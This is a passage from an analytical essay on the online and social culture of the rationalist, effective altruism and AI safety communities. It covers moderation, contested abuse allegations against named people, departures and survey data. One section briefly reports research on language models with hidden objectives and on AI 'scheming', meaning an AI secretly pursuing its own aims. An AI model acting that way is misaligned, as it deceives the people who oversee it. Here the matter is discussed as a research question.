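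Alexander also classified ten random comments and found four neutral, three left-leaning and three conservative. With so few comments, the true conservative share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Neither the survey nor the sample covers readers who looked at the thread and never returned.

He defended free inquiry on grounds that didn't depend on the thread being balanced. He listed views that are now widely taboo, such as the belief that Islam threatens the existence of the West, and argued that each had at times won over whole cultures. He thought that people who trusted the consensus would have been badly wrong for most of history, and that the best remedy anyone has found is to let everybody speak and then sort out the arguments. Several participants said they had found nowhere else to do this. One, who was friendly to social-justice politics, said what they had learned from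 the thread had made the thinking of several dozen like-minded friends more sophisticated.

Alexander thought that spam, slurs and abuse were easy to remove, and that the hard case was a polite, persistent advocate of something repugnant. No fair rule about manners gives a moderator grounds to remove that person. Yet even if such posts make up only 1% of a forum, its enemies can make them all that outsiders hear about it. If the moderator bans the advocate, the enemies move on to the next most offensive opinion. Alexander had also come to think that his blog might do some good in AI, charity and the reform of science, and that this would be harder during a harassment campaign.

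A group of moderators moved the thread to a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, where the leading post had 4,243 comments after a week. The community later moved to its own website. *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 6, 2026* (2026) shows the weekly thread still running, with a request that people aim for "light over heat". The split let those who wanted the conversation continue it without Alexander's name attached. It is unknown whether anyone who had avoided the old subreddit then came back. The quarrel over association returned in 2024, when people objected to some of the speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven.

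### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Accusations of mistreatment raise a different difficulty because readers have to decide what happened before they can judge it. Jessica Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) responded to a former member's account of psychological harm at Leverage Research, another Bay Area group. Other rationalists had said that their own norms would prevent such things. Taylor replied that most of what the former member described had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

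She described a workplace where researchers were told not to ask each other about their projects, and where people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing the timing might make it arrive sooner. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She came to believe that she could wreck the world through small mental acts. She asked whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could wreck the world.

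She counted at least three other people in the same social circle who had also entered psychiatric hospitals. She acknowledged that this was hard to attribute to either organisation, asked readers not to look for scapegoats, and said she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Someone writing for her former employer thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, and hesitated to add criticism in case it discouraged others from complaining. In a long comment, Alexander attributed the cluster of breakdowns mainly to the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. He alleged that this circle had urged people to take drugs, made them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and discouraged them from seeking treatment. He said he did not have hard evidence for every point. After talking to Vassar, he added that Vassar disagreed, but that they both thought there had been a cluster of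 related cases around 2017 and that Vassar might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly contributed through his ideas, which Vassar denied.

In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reported that her post had more than 200 karma before Alexander's comment and had since fallen to 61, while the comment had reached 382. LessWrong weights votes, so these changes may reflect far fewer voters than points. At four points each, 35 strong downvotes would account for the post's drop.

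She disputed his explanation point by point. Before she talked much with Vassar, she had taken psychedelics and already thought people around her were behaving harmfully. Friends who were in touch with Vassar had cared for her at home for a week and then sent her to hospital. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with him a good deal said he was not the main cause. A third had been fixated on him but had hardly spoken to him. At least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with him.

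Her examples are evidence against blaming one man for the whole cluster, but they don't establish that MIRI caused it. Establishing that would require knowing how many people belonged to the circle and how often people of the same age who take the same drugs become psychotic elsewhere.

Votes on the first post combined two judgements, so a reader who valued Taylor's testimony but thought her explanation wrong could not express both views with one vote. With her consent, LessWrong's team tested separate votes on the follow-up. *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* describes one vote for a comment's overall merit and another for agreement with it, which let people keep an account visible while disputing it.

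One commenter who reported similar experiences at MIRI and CFAR suggested that people who cared about AI risk might keep quiet and accept the official account for fear of being blacklisted, because a few closely connected groups controlled nearly all the money for unconventional work on the problem.

Care for people in crisis was also informal. In a discussion under *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, someone who had helped lead CFAR recalled keeping track of bad mental health episodes among rationalists and spending more than 200 hours on psychosis. They saw their main duty as recruiting people to work on AI risk. They mostly stopped around 2018, partly because of conflict with Vassar and partly because some effective altruists were criticising them and CFAR.

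### The TIME and Bloomberg reports

In February 2023, TIME published allegations by women in effective altruism that men in the movement had sexually harassed or abused them. Bloomberg followed in March with a feature on rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers in the Bay Area. Its reporter interviewed eight women, who described harassment and abuse as distressingly common. Five women alleged sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. Several said they had suffered professionally for complaining. One said she lost job offers and conference invitations after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, and that people told her such allegations set back AI safety.

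Five accusers are enough to show that something may be badly wrong, but not how common misconduct is. Reporters look for people who have something to report, so five accusers in eight interviews is not an estimate of the rate among women who attend meetups. Individual cases can show how a community comes to protect an accused man, and Bloomberg reported one in which the institution itself admitted failure.

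In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked for CFAR of abusing them during relationships. A CFAR committee had looked into earlier claims against him and circulated a summary that largely cleared him. The committee called him "an important community hub" and an ally of CFAR's goals. After an outcry CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. CFAR's apology for its handling of the complaints doesn't prove each allegation. But the wording of the summary suggests the committee weighed his usefulness to the cause alongside the evidence.

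On the EA Forum, a commenter with long experience of the Bay Area called the article misleading because it gave few dates. Many of the incidents were years old, and some of the men were no longer welcome at rationalist events, so readers could wrongly conclude that nobody had acted.

Another user replied that the identifiable cases were a biased sample. If ten women complained, and the community backed five of them and punished the other five, the first five could safely let a journalist print identifying details, while the others would be afraid to. The community would then have behaved well in every identifiable case. A third user thought there might also be a bias in the opposite direction, since some anonymous accusers might never have complained to anyone in the community, or might have received support and not mentioned it. The number of women in each group is unknown, so neither the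 article nor its critics can establish how the community usually responds.

The threads could discourage people from speaking. An AI researcher had written on the forum about the unwanted sexual attention she received from men in effective altruism. According to Bloomberg, users strongly downvoted the post and she eventually removed it. A commenter who knew some of the women in the article said they felt safe talking because they had left these circles and built other networks. One accuser had left the Bay Area community and moved to Canada, where she continued to work on AI.

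### Nonlinear

Later that year Ben Pace, the LessWrong moderator, published an accusation against Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. Its founders, Kat Woods, Emerson Spartz and his brother Drew, travelled from country to country and lived with some of their staff. *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) concluded that two former employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, had horrendous experiences there and stayed silent for fear of retaliation.

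Pace spent between 100 and 200 hours on the investigation and interviewed Nonlinear's founders and 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the organisation. He warned readers that much of his material came from a search for negative information, so they should compare it with the worst a similar search might find about anyone. He paid each of the two women $5,000 of his own money for their time and courage. He was paying them for real work but also rewarding an accusation, and some readers will trust their testimony less as a result.

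In December the founders published *Nonlinear's Evidence*, with an appendix of about 200 pages. They accused Pace of refusing to look at evidence they had offered him before he published. The two sides' accounts differ on these main points:

| Matter | Alice and Chloe's account, as Pace reported it | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1,000 a month and little financial independence | $1,000 a month on top of travel and living costs, a package worth about $70,000 a year; Alice later set her own pay |
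| Isolation | Founders refused requests to live apart and advised against time with family and partners | Alice lived apart for two of her four months; Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five |
| Food | Alice had covid and barely ate for two days because nobody would fetch vegan food | The founders offered to cook vegan food and went out to buy more |
| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | It was legal medicine from a pharmacy |
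| Speaking out | Woods threatened Alice's career | Woods warned Alice to stop spreading falsehoods, or she would defend herself |

Documents can settle some of this, since bank records show who received what and messages may show who offered to cook. In *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?*, a discussion from the months between the two posts, a user quoted the founders' early account of the meals and asked whether Pace had seen the screenshots. Pace had already reported that Nonlinear disputed the story. He also corrected a sentence accusing all three founders of intimidation, because he had no report of Drew Spartz doing it.

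The last row is harder to judge because the two sides largely agree on what happened. By Nonlinear's own paraphrase, Woods told Alice that if Woods revealed what she knew, it would end Alice's career. The founders argue that people may warn a slanderer before they correct the record. Pace thinks that trying to stop former staff from describing bad experiences makes it impossible to find out whether worse has happened. The warning looks like self-defence if Alice was lying and like intimidation if she was mostly truthful. But Alice could not have known whether outsiders would believe her, and an honest employee in her position would have had reason to be afraid.

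The two sides also count differently. Nonlinear stresses that only two of its 21 employees complained. Pace understood that only two employees had worked in person and the rest remotely, and both of the in-person employees complained. Both figures can be right, but remote workers' good experiences are little help in judging what it was like to live in the founders' house.

Nonlinear argued that the women felt mistreated because both had long-standing mental health problems, and it published details of Alice's psychiatric history. The founders said they could not otherwise explain accusations they considered delusional. They also described 18 months of sleeplessness, rumours and withdrawn invitations. The founders' suffering could be real whether or not the accusations were true. Still, the reply could deter truthful accusers as well as false ones, because future employees who read it will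 learn that making an accusation may lead to their own medical history being made public.

In the comments on Pace's post, one user blamed weak boundaries more than bad character. She thought effective altruists encouraged strange living arrangements and then turned on the people involved when an arrangement failed. Another user answered that threatening people into silence was a matter of character. A third noted that most of the disputes could hardly have arisen if employer and employees had lived apart. Separate housing can be adopted as a remedy without first deciding who was lying.

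Opinion on the forum partly shifted after the rebuttal. One user later counted more than 90 votes agreeing and more than 30 disagreeing with a comment that said Nonlinear still looked bad. Chloe wrote that publication had made it easier to talk about experiences she had found painful and frightening to discuss.

In early 2025 one long-time effective altruist wrote that their heart was no longer in the movement. The first reason they listed was its turn towards AI, and others included defences of Nonlinear and comments excusing harassment and racism. Another user thought people had been honestly trying to take accusations seriously without starting a witch hunt.

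### Advice, event bans and their limits

CEA employs a Community Health team for problems of this kind. People can tell its staff in confidence about someone's behaviour and ask for advice. The staff can speak to the person concerned, warn the organisers of local groups, and bar the person from CEA's conferences. They can't dismiss anyone from another organisation, make a witness talk, or control who attends a private party.

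Confidentiality limits them further. A woman may report a man but ask the team not to tell him, because he would guess who had complained. The staff can support her and remember his name in case others come forward. But they can hardly ask for his side, and if they ban him without asking, he may never learn what he is supposed to have done. The staff also work for an organisation that promotes effective altruism, and a scandal would damage it. The police have more power and fewer ties to the movement, but one woman in Bloomberg's article who went to them said that people in the community then questioned her mental health.

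A commenter on the Bloomberg article was grateful for CEA's efforts but thought that most of the trouble came from the rationalist community, which had almost no way of handling complaints. Each organiser in that community decides whom to invite, which came up in the discussion of *Evil is bad, actually*, a more recent post that accuses Vassar and another person of causing serious psychological harm. No investigator's finding accompanies these accusations.

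A member of Lightcone's staff said that Vassar had been unwelcome at Lightcone's own events since about 2021, but another user had met him at a 2025 party at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus. Lightcone explained that organisations renting the campus set their own rules, and that it needs much stronger reasons to bar someone from the site. Some readers found this confusing, because newcomers who see someone at Lighthaven may assume that the community trusts him. A staff member told people not to assume this, noting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been there too.

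An organiser in the same discussion said he would exclude people from his events for threatening to sue for libel, because such threats silence a lot of legitimate criticism. He also refused to promise to investigate every exclusion, saying the work would drive him to quit. That is a reasonable limit for a host, but it means a person can lose their place in the field's social life without anyone having established the facts.

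In 2019, Anna Salamon, who led CFAR, publicly supported keeping Vassar away from people. She later apologised for her part in his ostracism and said that one of her unstated motives had been his criticism of her and her colleagues. She now thinks a community should protect its adult members by giving them more information about a person rather than telling them whom to avoid. One forum user cited the apology as evidence that prominent rationalists did not care enough about abuse.

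Her approach depends on accusers being willing to supply the information. In the comments on *Evil is bad, actually*, several readers complained that the post was vague and asked what Vassar had done. One defended strict standards of evidence even if they badly hurt vulnerable people, arguing that otherwise nobody could safely call a false accusation false. A woman replied that prominent rationalists had picked apart her wording in the same way when she reported a sexual assault. She said she felt sorry for any woman who let her guard down among them.

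## Accounts by people who left, and by outside observers

Moderators ban few established users, and many more people stop posting on their own. Some explain why, and a few outsiders have studied the culture they left. Those who left mention hostile comments, unexplained downvotes, unfamiliar language and the growing emphasis on AI. Moderators can do something about comments and votes but little when someone no longer shares the movement's priorities.

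### Nitpicking and the fear of comments

In a 2023 essay against Achmiz's style of commenting, Duncan Sabien compared it to Socrates questioning the Athenians. Sabien said Socrates won arguments by only attacking. He asked people to define an ordinary word and professed ignorance when they said the meaning was obvious, leaving them to do all the explaining. Sabien thought a city needs one such critic but cannot survive a generation of imitators, because the people who build things get tired of it and leave. He drew on a comment by Vaniver, who later defended the ban, about a time when LessWrong had little new writing. Some commenters wanted to be even harsher so that authors would improve. Vaniver asked the authors what would get them to write more, and they said harsh comments were a major drawback.

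Someone reposted the essay on the EA Forum from an anonymous account. The poster had used the forum for more than seven years, had over 2,500 karma, and had mostly stopped posting there and on LessWrong for the reasons Sabien gave. They guessed, without giving a basis, that for every well-known writer who left over harsh comments, tens of others or even more than a hundred left silently. Their own withdrawal is better evidence, since they were an established member and preferred to explain it anonymously.

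One reply described how nitpicking can discourage an author who has not yet published anything. The author wants to start from a rough premise, such as that adults are smarter than children, and somebody objects that some children are smarter than some adults. The objection is correct, but it derails the argument. An author who has seen this often enough expects it while typing the premise and abandons the draft. Counting hostile comments under published posts would not measure this effect.

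Another user felt anxious about posting and said that the prospect of criticism outweighed "temporary status amongst strangers on the internet". They usually overcame the anxiety only when a subject upset them, such as a scandal in the movement, and suspected that others were the same because articles about scandals drew so many comments. If they are right, fear of criticism deters ordinary contributions more than angry ones.

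This user didn't find the EA Forum unusually rude. People there often thanked authors, and the moderators seemed more attentive than Reddit's. But many featured posts were by people with doctorates whom an EA organisation had paid to do the research, and the user's own ideas looked poor by comparison. The user worried that eventually only employees of such organisations and people who enjoy disagreement would post. Stricter rules about manners would not help someone who is intimidated by the quality of other posts.

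A prolific commenter in the same discussion examined their own behaviour. Several central figures in effective altruism had told the commenter that they hated posting on the forum and were scared of the comments. After FTX collapsed, the commenter had set up play-money betting markets on whether the movement's leading figures would be convicted of fraud, but soon deleted them and now regretted them. The commenter had also posted polls during a scandal so people could express an opinion without defending it in public. Some readers were grateful, while others thought the polls gave a false picture of what members believed. The commenter did not think everyone could just be kinder, because kindness sometimes conflicts with truth.

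A user who wanted authors to be able to turn comments off had noticed that people who once said they were afraid to post had joined in recent pile-ons. This overlap between frightened and hostile users makes it harder to fix the problem by removing a few people.

### Downvotes without a reason

A newcomer interested in AI safety commented on the EA Forum that it was ironic to debate rights for AI while people still contest basic human rights. Downvotes pushed their karma below zero, and they had to wait five days before each new post. They then argued in a post that unsafe AI already exists because it learns from the records of an unsafe humanity. Readers downvoted the post within hours, and nobody replied. The newcomer concluded that the forum was an echo chamber where dissent was unwelcome.

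One commenter replied that every intellectual community takes some claims as starting points, considers others mistaken but worth discussing, and ignores the rest. Biologists, for example, don't spend much time on religious alternatives to evolution. A community has a problem if it considers too few unorthodox ideas worth discussing, but one ignored post can't establish that. People whose work gets no response tend to feel that others dismissed it dogmatically, whether or not it deserved attention. The commenter wondered what would be more reliable evidence and called the question tricky.

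One test would be to show people outside the forum a sample of posts with the votes and names removed. If they rated the sceptical posts as highly as the conventional ones, but forum users had downvoted the sceptical posts much more, the newcomer's suspicion would look justified. Without such a test, the story is stronger evidence of uninformative feedback than of dogmatism, because the newcomer learned that readers disliked the post but had no way of finding out whether they thought it false, unoriginal or badly argued.

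### Jargon and the turn to AI

The long-time effective altruist who had lost enthusiasm for the movement by 2025 also disliked how its members write. "Nobody talks normal in this community," they complained. They thought LessWrong's vocabulary made writers look clever but harder to understand, and that LessWrong's culture had displaced the one the movement still had in about 2015. In some rules of thumb for the forum, they asked people to define words such as "truthseeking" when using them in an unusual sense, spell out abbreviations, and say who people are before referring to them by surname.

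This person also rejected forecasts that extremely capable AI would arrive soon, so clearer prose would not have kept them. Another member left because the movement had gone from concrete projects to research on how possible technologies might affect hypothetical beings. They also thought "questionable actors" were using the forum's openness to spread their views. The member had followed effective altruism for years before creating an account and intended to keep donating. An Open Philanthropy employee suggested filtering the forum by topic and following charities on Twitter. That could help a reader tired of AI posts, but not one who no longer wants to be associated with the movement.

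A third person, one of the forum's more active users, stopped posting after concluding that they no longer knew what "effective altruism" meant and disagreed with much of its moral philosophy. The forum had also made them unhappy, often because they saw criticisms of the movement go unanswered. Yet they had become more involved in AI safety professionally, so counting closed accounts would overstate how many people have left the field.

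The first two departures fit Yudkowsky's theory of evaporative cooling, since people who doubted the emphasis on AI left and the remaining group became more uniform. The field may not have lost any researchers, because neither person seems to have wanted to work on AI risk, but it lost readers who might have questioned the field's assumptions.

These accounts all come from people who cared enough to write a farewell or a complaint. Interviews with insiders have the opposite bias. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of loosely structured interviews with people in the field, the interviewer warned that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI threatens human existence. Neither kind of account can show how common an experience is.

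### Ahmed and colleagues' study

The main academic study of this culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues from Princeton. The study describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argues that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

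They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted there. Eventually the student realises that the community that influenced these decisions also influences companies, universities, journalists and governments. Nobody has deceived the student, but if friends, reading and career advice all come from one network, the student will rarely hear a good objection from someone outside it.

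Ahmed had been meeting members of this community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. She began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was putting large sums into the field and she expected the field's influence to grow. She told Justin Hendrix in a 2024 podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used FTX money to take a semester off teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without asking about the ideas behind the funding.

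In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a philosophy podcast episode, Ahmed said that most of the people she interviewed seemed very earnest and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. She had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss AI risk without being stigmatised. This may explain why the same forum can appeal to newcomers who are tired of hearing that AI risk is science fiction and repel those who doubt the risk and find that the forum no longer debates the question.

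Ahmed also noted that people post research on the forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work. She openly criticizes the field and regards much of the concern about AI wiping out humanity as hype. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday about power in AI. Its editors had collected papers that were struggling to get published, and one of them told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found such work too negative about the AI community. Contributors reviewed each other's papers, which may have kept defensive reviewers from blocking good work. But it also means that people who shared some of the authors' concerns did part of the checking, as also happens in AI safety.

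On LessWrong, AI safety researchers hardly responded to the paper. Someone posted the abstract and introduction there, and the post got three comments, none of which engaged with the argument. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify the main point, the person who had shared it explained that they hadn't written it, and the third comment was about formatting.

A fuller debate followed *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article reported that many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, work with and date one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers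 outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

Some readers of Transformer said this was out of date. One said that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now pays for advertisements on LinkedIn to reach people outside the movement, and expected that a fair comparison would show academia to be at least as insular. Another said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences, and that the British government's AI institute had found twice as many academic projects worth funding as its £15 million could cover. But a person who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article and thought researchers spent too little time checking their assumptions. The examples of outreach are good evidence that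 the field recruits more widely than it did, but they don't show whether recruits who disagree with its assumptions stay.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Many people who study the harms of AI never joined these forums and consider themselves part of a different field, AI ethics. They work on problems such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition. In a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, researchers found that most connections were within each field and that the links between the two were fragile.

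Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected the complaints each side makes about the other:

| Subject | Ethics researchers' complaint | Safety researchers' complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the work | Safety researchers dismiss present harms as "pet issues" or treat concern about them as a bid for status | Ethics researchers call extinction risk a fetish or a religion instead of answering the argument |
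| Careers | Companies punished people who raised these harms, and some of those companies now invest heavily in safety | People who raise catastrophic risks in good faith are punished socially and professionally |
| Motives | A wealthy, mostly white and male group neglects harms that fall on minorities | Critics condemn a whole field for the ideology they attribute to it |

Bristow and colleagues present these as stereotypes and argue that many people's views fit neither camp. Both sides distrust technology companies' promises and support some of the same regulation. The list of stereotypes doesn't measure how often anyone was mistreated, but members of each field report much the same experience of the other. A researcher who expects contempt has little reason to post on the other side's forum, even if its moderators would be welcoming.

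The philosopher Émile Torres spent ten years in the movements that gave rise to AI safety and worked largely on that subject, but told Hendrix that their work now focuses more on AI ethics and social justice. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have since argued that a group of related ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism, drives the race to build very powerful AI. Safety researchers object that this argument lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

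Critics who stayed closer to the movement sometimes got a warmer reception. When Luke Kemp and a co-author published a paper criticising the methods used to study existential risk, one EA Forum user said they were sorry for what the co-author had been through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Another user praised the offer for its lack of defensiveness. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has since broadened, partly in response to critics, to include more work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

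People also feel like outsiders elsewhere in AI research. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe their experience as three graduate students in computing departments. A data science assignment told them to delete unusual medical records as noise, and they recognised people like themselves among the records. An automatic grading program gave them no way to object. Their analysis is based on 16 hours of conversation with each other, so it is weak evidence of how typical their experience is. But that experience did not involve rationalist forums, so anyone who blames those forums for the narrowness of AI safety needs to show that they are worse than an ordinary computer science department.

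### Errors and who found them

If insularity harms a community's thinking, there should be mistakes that outsiders would have caught. The clearest example is the praise some rationalists have given LessWrong for recognising the danger of covid early. The long-time effective altruist who had lost heart tested this claim by comparing the dates of LessWrong posts with events elsewhere. The New York Times reported on 2 February 2020 that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely, but LessWrong users did not sound very worried in their posts until the middle or end of the month. The site's most prominent warning to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the American public health agency told people to expect serious disruption.

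This person openly disliked LessWrong, but anyone can check the dates. They count against the idea that the forum was ahead of everyone else, although public posts do not show what members were saying or doing in private. The flattering story had spread among people who had little reason to question it, and the person who checked it was already estranged from them.

The forecast *AI 2027* used a mathematical model to support a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A critic who writes as titotal found serious flaws in how the model was built. A user who had read a draft of the critique explained that many different curves could fit the data, since one important series had only 11 points. The choice of curve therefore depended mostly on what the forecasters already believed. These flaws weaken the model as evidence but don't show that rapid progress is unlikely.

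By then the forecast had a large audience, and another EA Forum user complained that 80,000 Hours had made it the subject of the first video on a new channel and presented it as based on research. Well-connected people had promoted a weak model, but titotal, a critic on the same forums, had criticized it severely and in detail. Yet titotal had discussed the criticism privately with the authors, and the user who read the draft praised them for their openness. The critique is a good example of persistent, detailed checking that didn't require contempt.

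Hasty criticism can also be wrong. A sceptic commenting on the EA Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* dismissed an experiment in which teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective, thinking the successful teams had merely searched the training documents for malicious instructions. In an edit, the sceptic acknowledged that the teams seemed to have used a cleverer method, but remained unimpressed. The original comment also raised a fair question, since a team without access to the model's internals or training data had failed.

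The evidence about research papers is less direct. According to Transformer, some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. This wastes effort but need not produce false results. The article also quotes a paper warning that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language 50 years ago. Most of the scheming studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect such behaviour, so they may read too much into ambiguous results. The quoted passage does not name a finding that turned out to be false.

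In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed new research norms in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, drawing on safety engineering and studies of reproducibility. The paper starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will never do something dangerous. A score of 99.9% may be excellent for the first purpose, but for the second, the failures in the remaining 0.1% matter most. Navaie therefore sets out eight principles, one of which is that people independent of the authors should verify important claims.

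In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With a sample this small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of AI research. The result suggests that outside checking is uncommon in alignment research, but it can't show that the community's closeness is the cause or that the unchecked claims are wrong.

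*Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*, an EA Forum post, urges members not to rely on the community's consensus about how useful peer review is or whether the forum is good at finding the truth. Asking regulars would be a poor test of the forum, since those who found it useless have mostly left. A better test would have specialists with no ties to the movement look for errors in a sample of influential posts, then check how many of those errors commenters had already found and how politely they had pointed them out.

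Another EA Forum user described a gap that such a test would miss. The user said that organisations working on long-term risks get little public evaluation, partly because the people qualified to judge them are friends with their staff and go to the same conferences. Criticising a colleague's organisation is frightening if the colleague might resent it. The user thought one donor's annual reviews of the field were strong, but said they mostly highlighted good work. A community can therefore criticise authors' wording too much while rarely questioning how its organisations spend their money.

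## What surveys show about who takes part and who leaves

Few people who leave write a farewell post. Surveys reach many more people, but mostly those who have stayed. The two longest-running are the EA Survey, conducted by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and an unofficial census of LessWrong readers. Respondents to both choose whether to take part. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists or rationalists from which to draw a random sample, so there is no way to check how closely the respondents resemble the rest.

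### Who answers

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. The share of women has stayed between 22% and 30% since 2014. Three-quarters of respondents were white, down from 83% in 2018. The average age rose from 27 to 32 in ten years, partly because people now join later, at about 28 instead of 25.

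LessWrong's readers are mostly male. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* reported that 89% of respondents to that year's census were male and 8.4% female. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had been female at birth. Readers of Alexander's own blog have a similar sex ratio, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which compares his 2025 reader survey with a long-running survey of American adults.

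| Survey | Respondents | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2011 | 1,090 | 89% | 8.4% |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 | 76% | 15.5% |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 279 | 81% | 11.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | about 6,000 | 87.8% | 12.1% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | 68.8% | 26.3% |

The 2023 and 2024 LessWrong figures count trans women as women and trans men as men, while the blog's figures are for sex. The drop in LessWrong's share of women between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance, since the surveys counted 84 women in 2023 and 32 in 2024. Different people also answer each time. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 72% of that year's respondents had never taken an earlier census.

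The average age in the LessWrong census was about 30 in 2022 and 32 in 2024. Astral Codex Ten readers averaged 37.6, but that figure is rough because Alexander rounded ages to the nearest ten years before releasing the data, according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

The number of people who answer the LessWrong census is a poor guide to the size of the community. It grew from 166 in 2009 to 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020 and has since varied between 186 and 558. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of polls, lists the 2016 census as the "Diaspora Survey", after the readers who had scattered to other sites. Responses halved between 2023 and 2024, which the organiser of the recent censuses blamed partly on a busy December in which he publicised the survey less. He still called the demographic answers "our best view into who's using the site" in his call for the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*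 (2025), which stayed open into January 2026.

The surveys describe committed users best. In 2024, 27% of census respondents said that at least one of their posts had reached the front page. The organiser didn't believe this was true of LessWrong users in general and attributed it to the kind of person who fills in a census. A third of respondents had never posted or commented, but the share is probably much higher among all readers.

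### Satisfaction and plans to stay

Rethink Priorities asks people to rate their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. In 2024 the average was 7.11, and about 47% chose 8 or higher. Men averaged 7.24 and everyone else 6.88. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the analysts adjusted for other differences between respondents, but it is small compared with the spread of answers. A randomly chosen man would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen respondent from the other group about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

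White respondents averaged 7.13 and others 7.22, a difference well within the margin of error. Non-white respondents were also a little more likely to say that effective altruism had improved their mental health. This may seem surprising after the dispute over Bostrom's email, but the averages are compatible with at least two explanations. Most non-white members may have felt little effect from the dispute, or those who were most upset may have left by 2024.

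People who gave AI risk a high priority were more satisfied than those who did not. People who gave global poverty and health the highest priority were less satisfied than those who gave it middling priority. Rethink Priorities pointed out that some people may give high ratings to everything, which would make support for any cause appear to be linked to satisfaction. That habit can't explain the lower satisfaction among those who gave global poverty the highest priority. The pattern fits the complaints of members who left over the movement's turn to AI, though it doesn't show that the turn made anyone unhappy.

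Respondents also rated how likely they were to still be involved in three years, on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 7 ("certain"). Rethink Priorities classed 86% of them as likely to stay and fewer than 5% as unlikely. The average rating was 5.58 among men and 5.41 among other respondents. People who ranked AI risk highly were about as likely to expect to stay as people who did not.

Two questions added in 2024 were closer to measuring whether members thought others would feel welcome. 53% rated their comfort in telling people about their involvement above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and 70% agreed, on a seven-point scale, that they would be comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces. The other 30% were neutral or disagreed, which is a fairly large share of people who had chosen to stay.

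About 14% of respondents said that effective altruism had harmed their mental health, and 37% said it had helped. The figures in *EA Survey 2022* were similar, at 16% and 37%. Highly engaged members reported harm about twice as often as less engaged ones, but they also reported benefits more often.

LessWrong's 2024 census included a question on how likely people were to recommend the site to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 6 out of 10. Of 237 people, 50 gave a 9 or 10, while 62, about a quarter, gave a 3 or lower despite being loyal enough to complete a very long questionnaire. The organiser used a chatbot to summarise what respondents disliked most, and the summary listed insularity, too much about AI, and difficulty getting into the material. It included no counts, so it is unclear how many people held each view.

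### How an average can hide departures

Suppose a community has 100 members, of whom 80 rate their satisfaction at 8 and 20 rate it at 4. The average is 7.2. If half of the unhappy members leave, the average rises to about 7.6, even though nobody has become happier and the community has lost a tenth of its members. A survey team that sees only the two averages may conclude that things are improving.

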